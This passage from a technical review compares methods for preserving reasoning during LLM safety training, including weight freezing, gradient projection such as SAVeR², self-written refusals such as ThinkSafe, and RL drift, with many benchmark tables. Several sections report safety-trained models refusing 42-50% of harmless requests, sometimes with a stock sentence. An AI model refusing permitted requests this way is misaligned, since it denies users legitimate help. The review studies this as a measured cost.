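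## Protecting reasoning by freezing its weights or correcting the update

Experimenters can confine safety training to low-conflict heads or refusal circuits. They can also work out what reasoning depends on and protect it. One way is to freeze the weights that matter most for reasoning and train the rest. Another is to let every weight change but remove the part of each update that would make reasoning worse.

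### How to score a weight's importance

Freezing starts with a score for every weight, based on examples of the ability to be kept. The simplest score is the average size of the weight's gradient:

Iᵢ = average of |∂ℓ/∂wᵢ|

Here ℓ is the loss on one example and wᵢ is the weight. A high score means a small change to the weight changes the loss a lot. The absolute value matters because the gradients from different examples mostly cancel out in a well-trained model.

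Another common score, the diagonal of the *Fisher information*, is the average squared gradient of log p(y | x). Near a minimum of the loss, moving weight i by δ raises the loss by about ½Fᵢδ², where Fᵢ is this average. Squaring gives higher scores to weights that matter a lot for a few examples. Suppose one weight has a gradient of 0.1 on every example, while another has a gradient of 1 on one example in ten and 0 on the rest. Both have an average absolute gradient of 0.1, but their average squared gradients are 0.01 and 0.1.

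Another way to score a weight is to set it to zero and measure how much the loss rises. A weight already close to zero then scores low, even if its gradient is large. This suits pruning, which removes weights permanently. Fine-tuning usually changes weights only slightly, so gradient scores better estimate the damage that freezing should prevent. They also take far less compute, because one backward pass gives the gradients of all the weights.

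Weights that score above a chosen threshold get a zero in the mask and stay fixed. As in Shi and colleagues' theory for attention heads, the product of the lengths of the reasoning and safety gradients on the trainable weights limits how much a small safety-training step can harm reasoning. If the fixed weights hold 99% of the reasoning gradient's squared length, the part on the trainable weights has a tenth of the original length, so this limit falls by at least 90%. But if safety training relies on the same weights, freezing them slows it down.

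### Freezing in practice

To preserve general language ability, Wan and Zhao (2026), in *Efficient Task Adaptation in Large Language Models via Selective Parameter Optimization*, scored weights by their average absolute gradient while training two models on the Pile, a large collection of varied text. They then protected the high-scoring weights while fine-tuning the models on questions about science, everyday physics or medicine. All runs used LoRA, mostly at rank 8.

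Each cell gives Llama-3.2-3B's perplexity on general text, followed by its accuracy on the new task. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better.

| Training | Science | Physics | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.94 / 95.1 | 4.94 / 48.5 | 4.94 / 18.5 |
| LoRA on the task | 5.05 / 96.2 | 5.43 / 48.8 | 5.04 / 53.7 |
| LoRA on the Pile, then the task | 5.31 / 96.1 | 5.58 / 46.9 | 5.15 / 53.1 |
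| LoRA with a Fisher penalty | 4.88 / 96.3 | 4.98 / 48.5 | 4.79 / 56.4 |
| Protecting high-scoring weights | 4.74 / 97.1 | 4.92 / 51.2 | 4.62 / 55.9 |

The fairest comparison is with the third row, which has the same two stages without the protection. Protection lowered perplexity by more than half a point in every column and raised accuracy. In the other model, GPT-J-6B, protection lowered perplexity by 0.05 to 0.14, but accuracy on the medical questions was lower with it (36.2%) than with plain LoRA on the task alone (38.4%).

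The Fisher penalty did nearly as well. It leaves every weight trainable but adds a term to the loss that grows as important weights move. Computing the Fisher scores took about 26 hours for the Llama model on one A800 graphics processor, compared with just over one hour for Wan and Zhao's scores.

It is unclear whether freezing weights produced these results. Wan and Zhao call their method a hard freeze, but in discussing the training curves they describe a penalty on moving away from the earlier weights, which would still let important weights drift. They also don't report what share of the weights they protected, or compare their selection with an equal number of randomly chosen weights. Hui and colleagues kept more factual recall by freezing a random half of each layer, so some of the benefit here could come from training fewer weights. Perplexity and multiple-choice accuracy are also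 weak evidence about long chains of reasoning.

RPSA, a 2025 method, aims to reduce the safety tax by freezing weights. Xie and colleagues describe it as using the diagonal of the Fisher information to find the weights critical for reasoning, then freezing them during safety training. Its advantage over training only a refusal circuit is that it measures which weights matter to the ability at risk. Its success depends on how many of the weights useful for safety remain trainable. Zhao and colleagues ran short of safety neurons when they excluded general-purpose ones, although they used a different score and a much smaller set of trainable weights.

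### Removing the harmful part of a gradient

Freezing a weight blocks every change to it, including changes that would help reasoning. Gradient projection is more selective. PCGrad, a 2020 method for training one model on several tasks, compares the tasks' gradients at each step. If the safety gradient g_s and the reasoning gradient g_r have a negative dot product, it replaces g_s with

g̃_s = g_s − (⟨g_s, g_r⟩ / ‖g_r‖²) g_r

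This subtracts exactly the part of g_s that points against g_r. If the dot product is zero or positive, g_s stays as it is.

Take a model with two weights, where g_r = (1, 2) and g_s = (2, −6). Their dot product is 2 − 12 = −10, and ‖g_r‖² is 1 + 4 = 5. The corrected gradient is therefore

(2, −6) + 2 × (1, 2) = (4, −2)

which is at right angles to g_r. With a step size of 0.01, the losses change by about these amounts:

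| Step | Safety loss | Reasoning loss |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected, along (2, −6) | −0.40 | +0.10 |
| Corrected, along (4, −2) | −0.20 | 0 |
| Second weight frozen, along (2, 0) | −0.04 | −0.02 |

Freezing weights by importance score would lock the second weight, which has the larger reasoning gradient. That protects reasoning but loses 90% of the safety gain. Projection loses only half. In general, it keeps a fraction 1 − cos² of the gain, where cos is the cosine between the safety and reasoning gradients, here −0.71.

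Projection removes one direction out of billions at each step, and the direction differs from step to step. The finished update can therefore have any rank and change every weight.

### Projection with and without head selection

Cai and colleagues combined PCGrad with selecting attention heads by conflict score. They calculated the protected gradient from the same 500 MMLU questions they had used for scoring. The results below give average capability, then safety, and higher is better for both. As before, "all heads" means a rank-32 LoRA on the query matrices.

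| Heads trained | Llama | Qwen | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 66.1 / 67.2 | 76.9 / 57.3 | 35.5 / 50.1 |
| All, no projection | 36.8 / 90.6 | 49.9 / 88.7 | 26.1 / 73.0 |
| All, projection | 59.7 / 89.8 | 74.1 / 77.0 | 38.6 / 58.9 |
| Random quarter, projection | 60.2 / 89.8 | 57.7 / 74.6 | 35.8 / 65.9 |
| High-conflict quarter, projection | 62.0 / 91.4 | 55.7 / 77.3 | 34.9 / 68.5 |
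| Low-conflict quarter, projection | 64.8 / 89.7 | 74.2 / 80.4 | 36.5 / 65.4 |

The Llama results are the best evidence for combining the two methods. Applying projection to all heads recovered 23 of the 29 points of lost capability and lowered safety by less than a point. Also restricting training to the quarter of heads with the least conflict recovered another five points at the same safety, while restricting it to a random quarter recovered less than one. GSM8K accuracy was 20.8% without projection, 71.0% with it, and 82.2% when training was also restricted to the low-conflict heads, close to the original 87.4%.

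In Qwen, selecting heads barely improved capability but made the model three points safer. In Mistral, projection over all heads scored two points higher on capability than the low-conflict quarter, but six points lower on safety. Projection over all heads also had the better GSM8K score in both models, with 88.2 against 84.4 in Qwen and 29.7 against 22.0 in Mistral. Cai and colleagues conclude that their combination has the best frontier in all three models, but in Mistral it only trades some capability for more safety.

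Projection preserves ability partly by weakening safety training. Applied to all heads, it lowered Qwen's safety score by 12 points and Mistral's by 14. Mistral resisted 82% of disguised WildJailbreak requests when trained without projection but 40% with it, only slightly more than the original model's 33%. A useful control would be to stop training without projection once it reached the same level of safety, then compare capability.

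Other results are hard to explain by the removal of gradient conflict alone. Projection should help most where the gradients are most opposed, but Qwen's high-conflict quarter gained less than one point of capability from it, and its GSM8K score rose only from 36.2 to 39.4. In Mistral, all four runs with projection scored 4 to 7 points higher on MMLU than the original model. PCGrad usually adds the corrected gradients of both tasks. If Cai and colleagues used it this way, the models were also learning from the MMLU questions, which could explain the improvement.

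### SAVeR²

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, built projection into reinforcement learning for reasoning models. Their method has five stages:

1. Fine-tune the model on 100 harmful requests, each with an answer that reasons about the danger before refusing.
2. Select safety and reasoning problems of moderate difficulty for that model.
3. Sample several answers to each problem and score them. GPT-4o grades the safety answers for recognising the danger, avoiding harmful content, keeping the reasoning consistent with the answer, and offering useful advice. For mathematics and code, the reward depends on the final answer or on running the program.
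4. Measure how much each reasoning problem's gradient conflicts with the safety gradient, and keep only the problems that conflict least.
5. Average the gradients of these problems to get g_r, correct the safety gradient, and update the weights.

Sun and colleagues derive the correction by finding the vector closest to g_s whose dot product with g_r is not negative. The solution has the same form as the PCGrad formula.

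The fourth stage keeps more of the safety gradient by leaving out the reasoning problems that most need protection. In the two-weight example, suppose one reasoning problem has the gradient (1, 2) and another has (2, 0). Only the first conflicts with the safety gradient. If the method keeps only the second problem, it finds no conflict and applies the full safety step, which raises the loss on the first problem by 0.10. Keeping both would have reduced that rise only to about 0.07, because the method protects the average of the problems and not each one.

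### What the guarantee covers

Sun and colleagues prove an upper limit on the total safety tax after T steps:

tax ≤ (L/2) · Σ ηₜ² ‖g̃_s + β g_r‖²

The sum runs over the training steps, β is the weight given to reasoning training, and L is the fastest rate at which the reasoning gradient can change as the model's parameters change. The proof shows that the corrected safety step does no harm to reasoning under a first-order approximation, which treats the loss as having a constant slope. Any remaining harm comes from the curvature of the loss.

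The proof assumes g_r is the true gradient of the whole reasoning objective. In training, g_r is computed from a small batch, and the fourth stage has already removed the problems with the most conflict. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover all reasoning problems.

The projection also assumes plain gradient steps. Adam's first step moves every weight by about the same amount, so the corrected gradient (4, −2) would produce a step along (1, −1). The dot product of this direction with g_r is −1, so the step harms reasoning again even though the projection worked as intended.

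The optimizer also affects the curvature term. Sun and colleagues trained their smaller models for up to 160 steps at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶. With plain gradient steps and gradients clipped to length 1, the limit on the tax would be about 2 × 10⁻⁹ L. With Adam, a step that moves each of 7 billion weights by the learning rate is about 0.42 long, and the limit would be about 14 L. So the guarantee is tight only for training that would hardly change the model.

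Other methods do take curvature into account. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning* addresses the reverse problem, where training on a new task has weakened a model's safety. It uses second-order information to make harmful answers less likely while preserving performance on the task. It also reports that fine-tuning leaves the shape of the loss on harmful content largely intact, which suggests that the safety behaviour has moved to less influential parts of the weights rather than being erased.

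### Results of SAVeR²

The table compares SAVeR² with ordinary reinforcement learning on a single safety reward. Both use GRPO, which samples several answers to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The models are DeepSeek's distillations of R1 into Qwen. LiveCodeBench is a set of 166 competitive programming problems. The general average also includes AIME24, HumanEval and a knowledge test.

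| Model | Training | WildJailbreak resisted | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench | General average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | none | 56.0 | 79.8 | 13.3 | 45.9 |
| | GRPO | 93.2 | 78.8 | 13.3 | 44.2 |
| | SAVeR² | 98.0 | 77.8 | 13.9 | 47.4 |
| 7B | none | 53.2 | 92.8 | 39.8 | 65.5 |
| | GRPO | 99.2 | 91.8 | 34.9 | 61.7 |
| | SAVeR² | 98.4 | 93.1 | 33.7 | 64.8 |
| 14B | none | 56.0 | 94.0 | 50.0 | 73.3 |
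| | GRPO | 95.2 | 92.8 | 49.4 | 72.5 |
| | SAVeR² | 100.0 | 93.2 | 51.2 | 73.8 |

SAVeR² made all three models much safer and kept their average general scores within 1.5 points of the originals. This is a good trade-off, but it doesn't quite eliminate the safety tax, although Sun and colleagues say it does. The 7B model solved ten fewer LiveCodeBench problems after training. Chance could explain part of that drop, but every other safety method they tested on this model also lowered its score.

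Projection seems to be only part of why the method preserves reasoning. When Sun and colleagues removed it from the 7B run, the model scored 90.6 on MATH500, about 12 problems below the full method, and solved two fewer problems on LiveCodeBench. Even without projection, the model had lost only about two points on MATH500. Removing the reasoning data gave the same MATH500 score and 30.1 on LiveCodeBench. Each of these figures appears to come from a single training run.

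In the main text, Sun and colleagues add the reasoning gradient to each update, so the model keeps training on mathematics and code, but their pseudocode applies only the corrected safety gradient. If the main text is right, some of the preserved reasoning comes from this continued training, which makes it hard to tell how much the correction itself protects.

The 7B model's high safety scores also came with many needless refusals. The scores match those of the version trained without harmless requests, which refused 42% of XSTest's harmless requests and an average of 48% across three over-refusal tests. Adding harmless requests to the training data cut the average to 22%, while resistance to WildJailbreak fell only from 98.4% to 95.6%. The untreated model refused about 5%. The comparison doesn't include mathematics or coding scores for the version with fewer refusals, so that version's safety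 tax is unknown.

The method affects more than refusals. On a benchmark that checks whether a model's reasoning recognises the risk in a request, the full 671-billion-weight R1 improved from 38% before training to 73% afterwards. Sun and colleagues also applied SAVeR² to Qwen3-4B-Thinking, which raised its resistance to WildJailbreak from 84% to 100% and lowered its MATH500 score by only 0.4 points.

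### Steering clear of the existing weights

Gradient projection needs reasoning examples at every step. In the October 2025 version of their paper on rank-one LoRA, Xue and Mirzasoleiman tried a fixed rule instead, which keeps the safety update away from directions the model's weights already use. They first measured the overlap between the original matrix W and the update Δ in two ways:

‖WᵀΔ‖ / (‖W‖ ‖Δ‖)  and  ‖U₁₆U₁₆ᵀΔ‖ / ‖Δ‖

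The left-hand measure is similar to a cosine similarity between matrices. In the right-hand measure, U₁₆ contains the 16 strongest output directions of W, and the ratio is the fraction of the update's length that lies in them. Each measure also has a version for input directions, so there are four measures in total.

In most kinds of matrix in the 14B reasoning model, the rank-4 LoRA update overlapped less with the original weights than the full fine-tuning update did on all four measures, though the differences were often small. Xue and Mirzasoleiman suggest that low overlap may help explain why LoRA preserves reasoning. Shuttleworth and colleagues' results are a reason for caution about that explanation, because the intruder dimensions that caused forgetting in their experiments were unlike any direction in the original matrix.

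Xue and Mirzasoleiman then tried to reduce the overlap further. They added a penalty on it during training, but changing the strength of the penalty made almost no difference. They also developed OrthoMerge, which edits the finished LoRA update before adding it to the model:

Δ′ = λ (I − UUᵀ) Δ (I − VVᵀ)

U and V hold the 64 strongest output and input directions of W, I is the identity matrix, and λ enlarges what is left. On AIME and GPQA, the best OrthoMerge model was safer and better at reasoning than any plain rank-4 LoRA model. On the coding tests, OrthoMerge's trade-off between safety and reasoning was slightly better on MBPP+ and slightly worse on HumanEval+. Xue and Mirzasoleiman call the gains modest and inconsistent. Trying several values of λ also gave OrthoMerge extra chances of a lucky score.

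The method needed λ because removing the directions on both sides made the model less safe. Many matrices in this model have 5,120 inputs or outputs. Removing 64 of 5,120 directions on each side would take away only about 2.5% of the squared size of an update that pointed in random directions, which should hardly matter. The drop in safety suggests that refusal training relies on some of the model's strongest existing directions.

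There is a more basic problem with using the weights as a guide. What an update does to reasoning depends on the vectors that enter the matrix during reasoning, and a direction can be weak in W and still be prominent in those vectors. *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (2025) therefore describes a reinforcement learning method that works with a matrix K representing general capabilities. If the columns of K are the inputs that W receives on general tasks, the condition on the update is

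ΔK = 0, and therefore (W + Δ)K = WK

The outputs for those inputs stay exactly the same. If every changed matrix meets this condition, each layer also passes the same vectors to the next, so the whole model responds to those texts as before, however large the update is. This is stronger than a first-order guarantee, but it covers only inputs that are linear combinations of the columns of K. With enough varied text, K spans every input direction, and only a zero update meets the condition. A practical method then has to treat directions in which the inputs are weak as if they were empty, which makes the guarantee approximate again.

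## Whether sparse weights or familiar training data explain what is preserved

Masks, adapters and projections impose limits on how fine-tuning can change a model's weights. Reinforcement learning, in which a model writes its own answers and training reinforces the ones that earn a reward, seems to need no such limits. Every weight is free to change, yet many stay the same, and the model usually loses less of its earlier ability than it would under SFT. Several experiments suggest that training on text the model wrote itself does more to preserve old abilities than leaving weights unchanged.

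### Sparse updates without a mask

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared ten published models before and after reinforcement learning. The models were trained with seven algorithms, including DPO, which the paper counts as reinforcement learning although it uses fixed pairs of answers. Reinforcement learning left between 68.5% and 96% of the weights unchanged, whereas SFT left only 6 to 15% unchanged. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, 86% of the weights were unchanged after more than 8,000 training steps.

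The changes were spread over nearly all matrices, and in the four models checked for rank, the updates averaged more than 99% of the maximum possible rank. LoRA instead changes every weight in a matrix, but its updates have low rank. Researchers have credited both kinds of update with preserving old abilities, so neither sparsity nor low rank can be necessary for preserving them.

Separate runs also tended to change the same weights. Two DPO runs that differed only in their random seed shared about 60% of their changed weights, compared with 37% expected by chance. When the data, seed and algorithm all differed, one run changed 59% of the weights that the other changed, compared with 23% expected by chance.

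Mukherjee and colleagues then went back to the original model and trained only the weights that had changed, using them as a mask. This did slightly better than full fine-tuning, scoring 72.2 against 69.8 on MATH500 in one model. More than 90% of the weights also ended at practically the same values in both runs, though much of that agreement is automatic because neither run changes the weights outside the mask. The comparison had no random mask as a control, and the method still requires a full fine-tuning run to find the mask.

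### How much of the sparsity is rounding

Most of these models store their weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with about two or three significant decimal digits. Near 0.01, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are about 0.00006 apart, so a weight has to move about 0.00003 before its stored value changes. With Adam and a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, that takes about 30 steps in the same direction. A weight of 0.0001 needs only one step, because bfloat16 numbers are much closer together near that value.

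Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, repeated their reinforcement learning runs in float32, a more precise 32-bit number format. The updates were no longer sparse, but the models performed identically. This is the best evidence that sparsity isn't why reinforcement learning preserves a model's existing abilities.

In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) also questioned how Mukherjee and colleagues had counted unchanged weights. The original count treated two weights as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001, so a tiny weight could double and still count as unchanged. Using a test suited to bfloat16, Zhu and colleagues found that 36 to 92% of weights were unchanged after reinforcement learning, and 0.6 to 19% after SFT. Much of the sparsity disappeared when they raised the learning rate.

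Two later papers on distributed training support the rounding explanation. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) found that gradients are dense, but most updates are too small to change the stored number at a typical learning rate of about 3 × 10⁻⁶. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) reports that about 99% of bfloat16 weights are unchanged each time the training machines send an update to the machines that generate answers, even though the float32 update can be nearly dense.

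Zhu and colleagues argue that a pretrained model's structure steers small updates away from its strongest directions, and that rounding only makes this pattern visible. They compared five runs that started from the same 1.5-billion-weight model but used different data and algorithms. In the layer they examined, the sets of changed weights had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.55 to 0.60, compared with 0.37 to 0.47 expected by chance. The changes favoured small weights and avoided *principal weights*, the largest entries in a low-rank approximation of the weight matrix.

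In one test, researchers rotated some attention matrices without changing the model's behaviour. The overlap between runs fell to chance level in those layers and stayed high elsewhere. However, rotation also changes the number in every position and its rounding threshold, so the test doesn't fully separate the effects of structure from those of rounding.

They also used masks to restrict which weights were trained. Training only the non-principal and small weights, about 70% of the model, followed the course of unrestricted training more closely than training a random selection with the same number of weights in each layer. Models learned slowly when only the principal half was trained. These experiments measured how well the models learned mathematics, not what they forgot, so they leave open whether such a mask would protect what a model already knows.

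### Drift in the model's outputs

Shenfeld and colleagues examined the model's outputs to find the cause of forgetting. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools, using either SFT or the reinforcement learning method GRPO. For each task, they trained dozens of models with different settings and plotted the Pareto frontier between performance on the new task and performance on six unrelated benchmarks, including MMLU and HumanEval. With GRPO, the benchmark scores hardly changed as the new skill improved. With SFT, they fell considerably for the same improvement, especially when the new task was mathematics. The trade-off remained when they repeated the SFT runs on the chemistry task with models of 7 and 14 billion weights.

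The best predictor of forgetting was how far the model's answers on the new task had drifted from the original model's. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

drift = average over requests x of Σ p₀(y|x) log [ p₀(y|x) / p(y|x) ]

Here p₀ is the original model, p is the fine-tuned one, and the sum runs over all possible answers y. It needs no examples of the old abilities.

Two models can be equally accurate and have very different drift. Shenfeld and colleagues showed this with a small image network that is given a handwritten digit and must output any digit of the same parity, so any even digit is correct for a 4. Suppose that, for a 4, the original network gives each even digit a probability of 16% and each odd digit 4%. One fine-tuned network raises every even digit to 19.8% and lowers every odd digit to 0.2%. Another gives zero 98.2% and each of the other nine digits 0.2%.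 Both are right 99% of the time, but the drift is 0.43 for the first and 3.11 for the second. Reinforcement learning tends towards the first kind of solution because it reweights answers the model already gives, while SFT on arbitrary labels can produce the second.

In this small network, Shenfeld and colleagues measured how much of the variation in forgetting each quantity explained:

| Quantity | Variation explained (R²) |
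|---|---|
| Drift, as defined above | 0.96 |
| Drift with p and p₀ exchanged | 0.93 |
| Change in weights, largest singular value | 0.58 |
| Change in weights, weighted by Fisher information | 0.58 |
| Change in internal vectors | 0.52–0.55 |
| Change in weights, sum of absolute values | 0.34 |

Drift explained less of the forgetting in the language models, with an R² of 0.71. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a weaker relationship, with a correlation of 0.52 across several models, methods and datasets. More drift did not always mean more forgetting. Drift is therefore a useful indicator of forgetting, but it leaves a lot unexplained.

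SFT can cause as little forgetting as reinforcement learning if its training examples are close to the model's own answers. In the image task, Shenfeld and colleagues calculated the fully correct labels closest to the original network's answers, and SFT on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning. *Retaining by Doing* found that language models forgot less when SFT used answers produced during reinforcement learning. In the chemistry task, sampling answers from the current model and training on the correct ones preserved old abilities about as well as GRPO.

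Updates also tend to be sparser when the training text is familiar to the model. In the cases Mukherjee and colleagues examined, SFT on a model's own accepted answers left 91% of the weights unchanged, while DPO on unfamiliar answers left about 7% unchanged. Learning rates probably differed too, but sparsity seems to be partly a by-product of training on familiar text.

### How a short refusal can teach a model to stop reasoning

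Some drift is unavoidable in safety training, because its purpose is to change the model's answers. In the theoretical part of their paper on ThinkSafe, Lee and colleagues separate the unavoidable part from the rest:

KL(r ‖ p₀) = −log α + KL(r ‖ p₀⁺)

For a given request, the training answers have distribution r and the original model's answers have distribution p₀. The original model answers safely with probability α, and p₀⁺ is the distribution of those safe answers. If all the training answers are safe, their KL divergence from the original model is KL(r‖p₀) = −log α + KL(r‖p₀⁺). The divergence is therefore at least −log α, which is 0.69 if the model answers safely half the time. The second term is zero only if the training answers are distributed like the model's own safe answers.

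The fixed sentence in DirectRefusal, "I should not answer this question!", is far from what the model would usually write. If the sentence has seven tokens and the model would give each one a probability of 10%, the whole sentence has a probability of one in ten million, or a negative log-probability of about 16.1 (natural log).

The position of the sentence probably adds to the damage. The chain of thought starts with it and ends right after it, so every example makes the model more likely to stop thinking early. The dataset has no harmless problems to teach the model when to keep thinking. When Xie and colleagues trained s1.1-7B on DirectRefusal, the model's MATH500 score fell from 81.4 to 10.2, and it refused about half of XSTest's harmless requests, often with the same stock sentence.

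Ten examples raised the model's average safety score from 38.3 to 89.3, and a thousand raised it to 99.5. Accuracy on MATH500 kept falling as Xie and colleagues increased the number of examples from 100 to 600. Most of the thousand examples may therefore have added little safety while doing considerable harm to reasoning, although the ten-example model already refused nearly half of the harmless requests.

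Lee and colleagues tested the effect of length using refusals the model had written itself. They deleted the reasoning from the refusals but kept it in the answers to harmless requests. This lowered the average reasoning score of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B from 67.6 to 64.1 and that of Qwen3-0.6B from 44.0 to 42.0, so short refusals harm reasoning somewhat even when their wording is familiar to the model.

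But length can't be the whole explanation. Xie and colleagues also trained s1.1-7B on R1-ACT, whose examples work through a request in three steps, and on STAR-1, whose examples reason about a written safety policy. The model's reasoning average fell from 57.8 to 21.1 with R1-ACT and to 40.7 with STAR-1.

### Rewriting refusals in the model's own words

Xie and colleagues blame the mismatch between the safety text and the model's own writing. Their remedy, distribution-grounded refinement (DGR), has the model rewrite the data before it trains on them:

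1. Give the model the original reasoning and ask it to express this in its own words.
2. Do the same separately with the final answer.
3. Reject any rewrite that is longer than 5,000 tokens or comments on the task instead of doing it, and use the original text in its place.
4. Run ordinary SFT on the result.

With full fine-tuning of s1.1-7B, the averages over four reasoning tests and three safety tests were as follows. Higher is better for both.

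| Dataset | Original text, reasoning / safety | Rewritten text, reasoning / safety |
|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 57.8 / 38.3 | – |
| DirectRefusal | 18.5 / 99.5 | 48.7 / 96.3 |
| R1-ACT | 21.1 / 98.4 | 42.3 / 98.4 |
| STAR-1 | 40.7 / 98.4 | 44.1 / 98.1 |

Rewriting DirectRefusal recovered 30 of the 39 points lost but lowered safety by three points. In s1.1-32B, rewriting recovered 13 of 21 points, but the model resisted 82% of WildJailbreak attacks instead of 92%. The clearest evidence of the benefit comes from R1-ACT, because average safety was the same with both versions.

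The rewriting may have changed the length of the reasoning as well as its style. A reasoning model asked to put a one-sentence thought into its own words could easily write several sentences, so some of the gain on DirectRefusal may come from longer reasoning. The small gain on STAR-1, which already contains developed reasoning, is consistent with this. Training on a version of DirectRefusal rewritten at a fixed length would test this explanation.

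Xie and colleagues also report that the models with the lowest reasoning scores had drifted furthest from the original model. They measured drift by comparing answers to the same MATH500 problems they used to measure accuracy. A model that no longer solves these problems will write different answers to them, so the correlation is weak evidence about the cause. The two series behind the correlation also seem to share a setting with 600 original examples, but accuracy there is 16.4% in one and 29.0% in the other, so single runs may vary by more than ten points.

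### Letting the model write the refusals

ThinkSafe goes further and has the model write the refusals from scratch. Lee and colleagues take harmful requests from SafeChain and prefix each with an instruction saying that the request is harmful and the model should refuse. A frozen copy of the model writes its reasoning and a refusal. For harmless requests, it answers without the instruction. Llama-Guard-3-8B filters out unsafe answers, and the model is trained on the rest, with the refusal instruction removed from the prompts.

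The closest comparison is with SafeChain itself, which has the same requests but answers by the full DeepSeek-R1. Both runs made three passes with LoRA on the query and value matrices. Each cell gives the reasoning average first and the share of harmful answers on HarmBench second:

| Model | Before | SafeChain answers | The model's own answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 45.0 / 68.4 | 39.9 / 58.6 | 44.0 / 40.4 |
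| Qwen3-1.7B | 64.9 / 52.7 | 60.9 / 47.3 | 64.4 / 28.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 74.5 / 38.2 | 73.9 / 43.7 | 77.2 / 9.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 76.1 / 35.1 | 78.7 / 41.2 | 78.4 / 9.1 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 53.8 / 67.3 | 53.5 / 59.3 | 57.3 / 53.0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 69.2 / 57.0 | 69.3 / 51.0 | 69.6 / 40.2 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 67.7 / 52.3 | 64.1 / 44.5 | 67.6 / 27.1 |

Models trained on their own answers were safer in every case and scored at least three points higher on reasoning in five of the seven. Over-refusal stayed low, at 6.4% or less on XSTest. The training method was the same, so the choice of weights can't explain the difference. The instruction to refuse probably explains much of the extra safety, but it is less obvious how it would help with mathematics.

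In another test, Lee and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B and R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which are about the same size, on each other's answers. Reasoning got worse in both. Qwen3-1.7B dropped 22.6 points to about 42, well below the 53.8 of the model that wrote the answers, so imitation of a weaker model evidently doesn't fully explain the loss. The loss also occurred with LoRA, so restricting the update to a low-rank correction on two kinds of matrix gave little protection against the effects of unfamiliar text.

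Familiarity doesn't predict every result, though. Lee and colleagues measured familiarity by perplexity under the original model. For Qwen3-1.7B, STAR-1's data was less familiar than ThinkSafe's, with a perplexity of 7.35 compared with 1.55. Yet training on STAR-1 left the model's reasoning average at 65.0, slightly above the averages for the original model and the ThinkSafe version. STAR-1 has only a thousand examples, and a small amount of unfamiliar text may do little harm under LoRA.

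RealSafe-R1, the 2025 project whose 7B model supplied the weights for the transplants by Zong and colleagues, applies a related idea to the distilled R1 models. Xie and colleagues describe its data as filtered safety reasoning from an existing reasoning model. That model was DeepSeek-R1, which the distilled models had already learned to imitate, so the text should be fairly familiar to them even though they didn't write it. Xie and colleagues nevertheless class it with SafeChain as data from outside the model. SafeChain's answers also come from R1, and the distilled Llama model still lost some of its reasoning ability when trained on them, so R1's text is evidently not always a good match for models distilled from it.

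### Reinforcement learning for safety

If self-written text protects reasoning, reinforcement learning should be a good way to teach safety. Jia, Baracaldo and Liu (2025), in *Beyond SFT*, compared the two methods on the requests in STAR-1. For SFT they used the answers that come with the dataset. For reinforcement learning, the model wrote its own answers and a separate reward model scored them. AIR-Bench, a safety test based on government regulations and company policies, gives the share of risky requests refused. The reasoning column is the average of GPQA, MATH500, AIME24 and AIME25:

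| Training | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, AIR-Bench / reasoning | Qwen3-8B, AIR-Bench / reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26 / 54.5 | 40 / 67.7 |
| SFT on STAR-1 | 59 / 54.5 | 51 / 68.1 |
| SFT on SafeChain | 25 / 52.7 | 29 / 64.7 |
| SFT on R2D-R1 | 41 / 50.6 | 43 / 59.9 |
| Reinforcement learning | 66 / 55.9 | 58 / 68.5 |

Reinforcement learning gave the best result on both measures, but it beat SFT on STAR-1 in reasoning by only 1.4 points in one model and 0.4 in the other, and SFT on STAR-1 did not lower the average. The choice of SFT dataset made a much larger difference, about eight points in Qwen3-8B. Jia and colleagues conclude that SFT is inherently limited, but their results fit a narrower claim, that training on some safety datasets harms reasoning.

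s1.1-7B had lost 17 points when Xie and colleagues trained it on the same dataset. Jia and colleagues used a different model, a tenth of the learning rate and a batch size of 256, which gives only about 20 training steps over five passes. Gentler training could explain much of the difference in results without any change in the data.

Jia and colleagues compared how reinforcement learning and SFT affect a chain of thought by measuring how uncertain the distilled Qwen model was at words such as "wait" and "alternatively", where it might try another approach. On AIME24 problems, the average entropy at these words was 3.12 before training, 3.00 after reinforcement learning and 2.73 after SFT. They suggest that SFT makes a model explore fewer solutions. However, SFT did not lower this model's AIME24 score, which was 46.3 before training and 46.9 after.

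Lee and colleagues trained Qwen3-0.6B using GRPO with a safety reward. The resulting model averaged 45.7 on reasoning, about one point above the original model and two above ThinkSafe. However, it was less safe than ThinkSafe, and training took 21 hours instead of three. When they added a penalty to ThinkSafe for drifting from the original model's answers to harmless requests, its reasoning average rose to 45.5. Reinforcement learning does not always preserve ability either. In the *SAVeR²* experiments, GRPO on a safety reward alone lowered a 7B model's general ability by almost four points.

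### An experiment to separate the two explanations

The existing studies mostly vary either the data or the weights, not both. Lee and colleagues used LoRA for every method they trained by SFT and left full fine-tuning for later work. They showed that familiar data help under LoRA, but not how much LoRA contributed. Xie and colleagues mostly used full fine-tuning, so restricting the weights can't explain their main results. Jia and colleagues mention no adapter. By contrast, Xue and Mirzasoleiman trained with rank-1 LoRA on the original DirectRefusal text and kept reasoning almost intact, so familiar text isn't always necessary.

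A small side experiment by Xie and colleagues comes closest to varying both. They trained s1.1-7B on both versions of DirectRefusal with QLoRA as well:

| Update | Original text, reasoning / safety | Rewritten text, reasoning / safety |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 18.5 / 99.5 | 48.7 / 96.3 |
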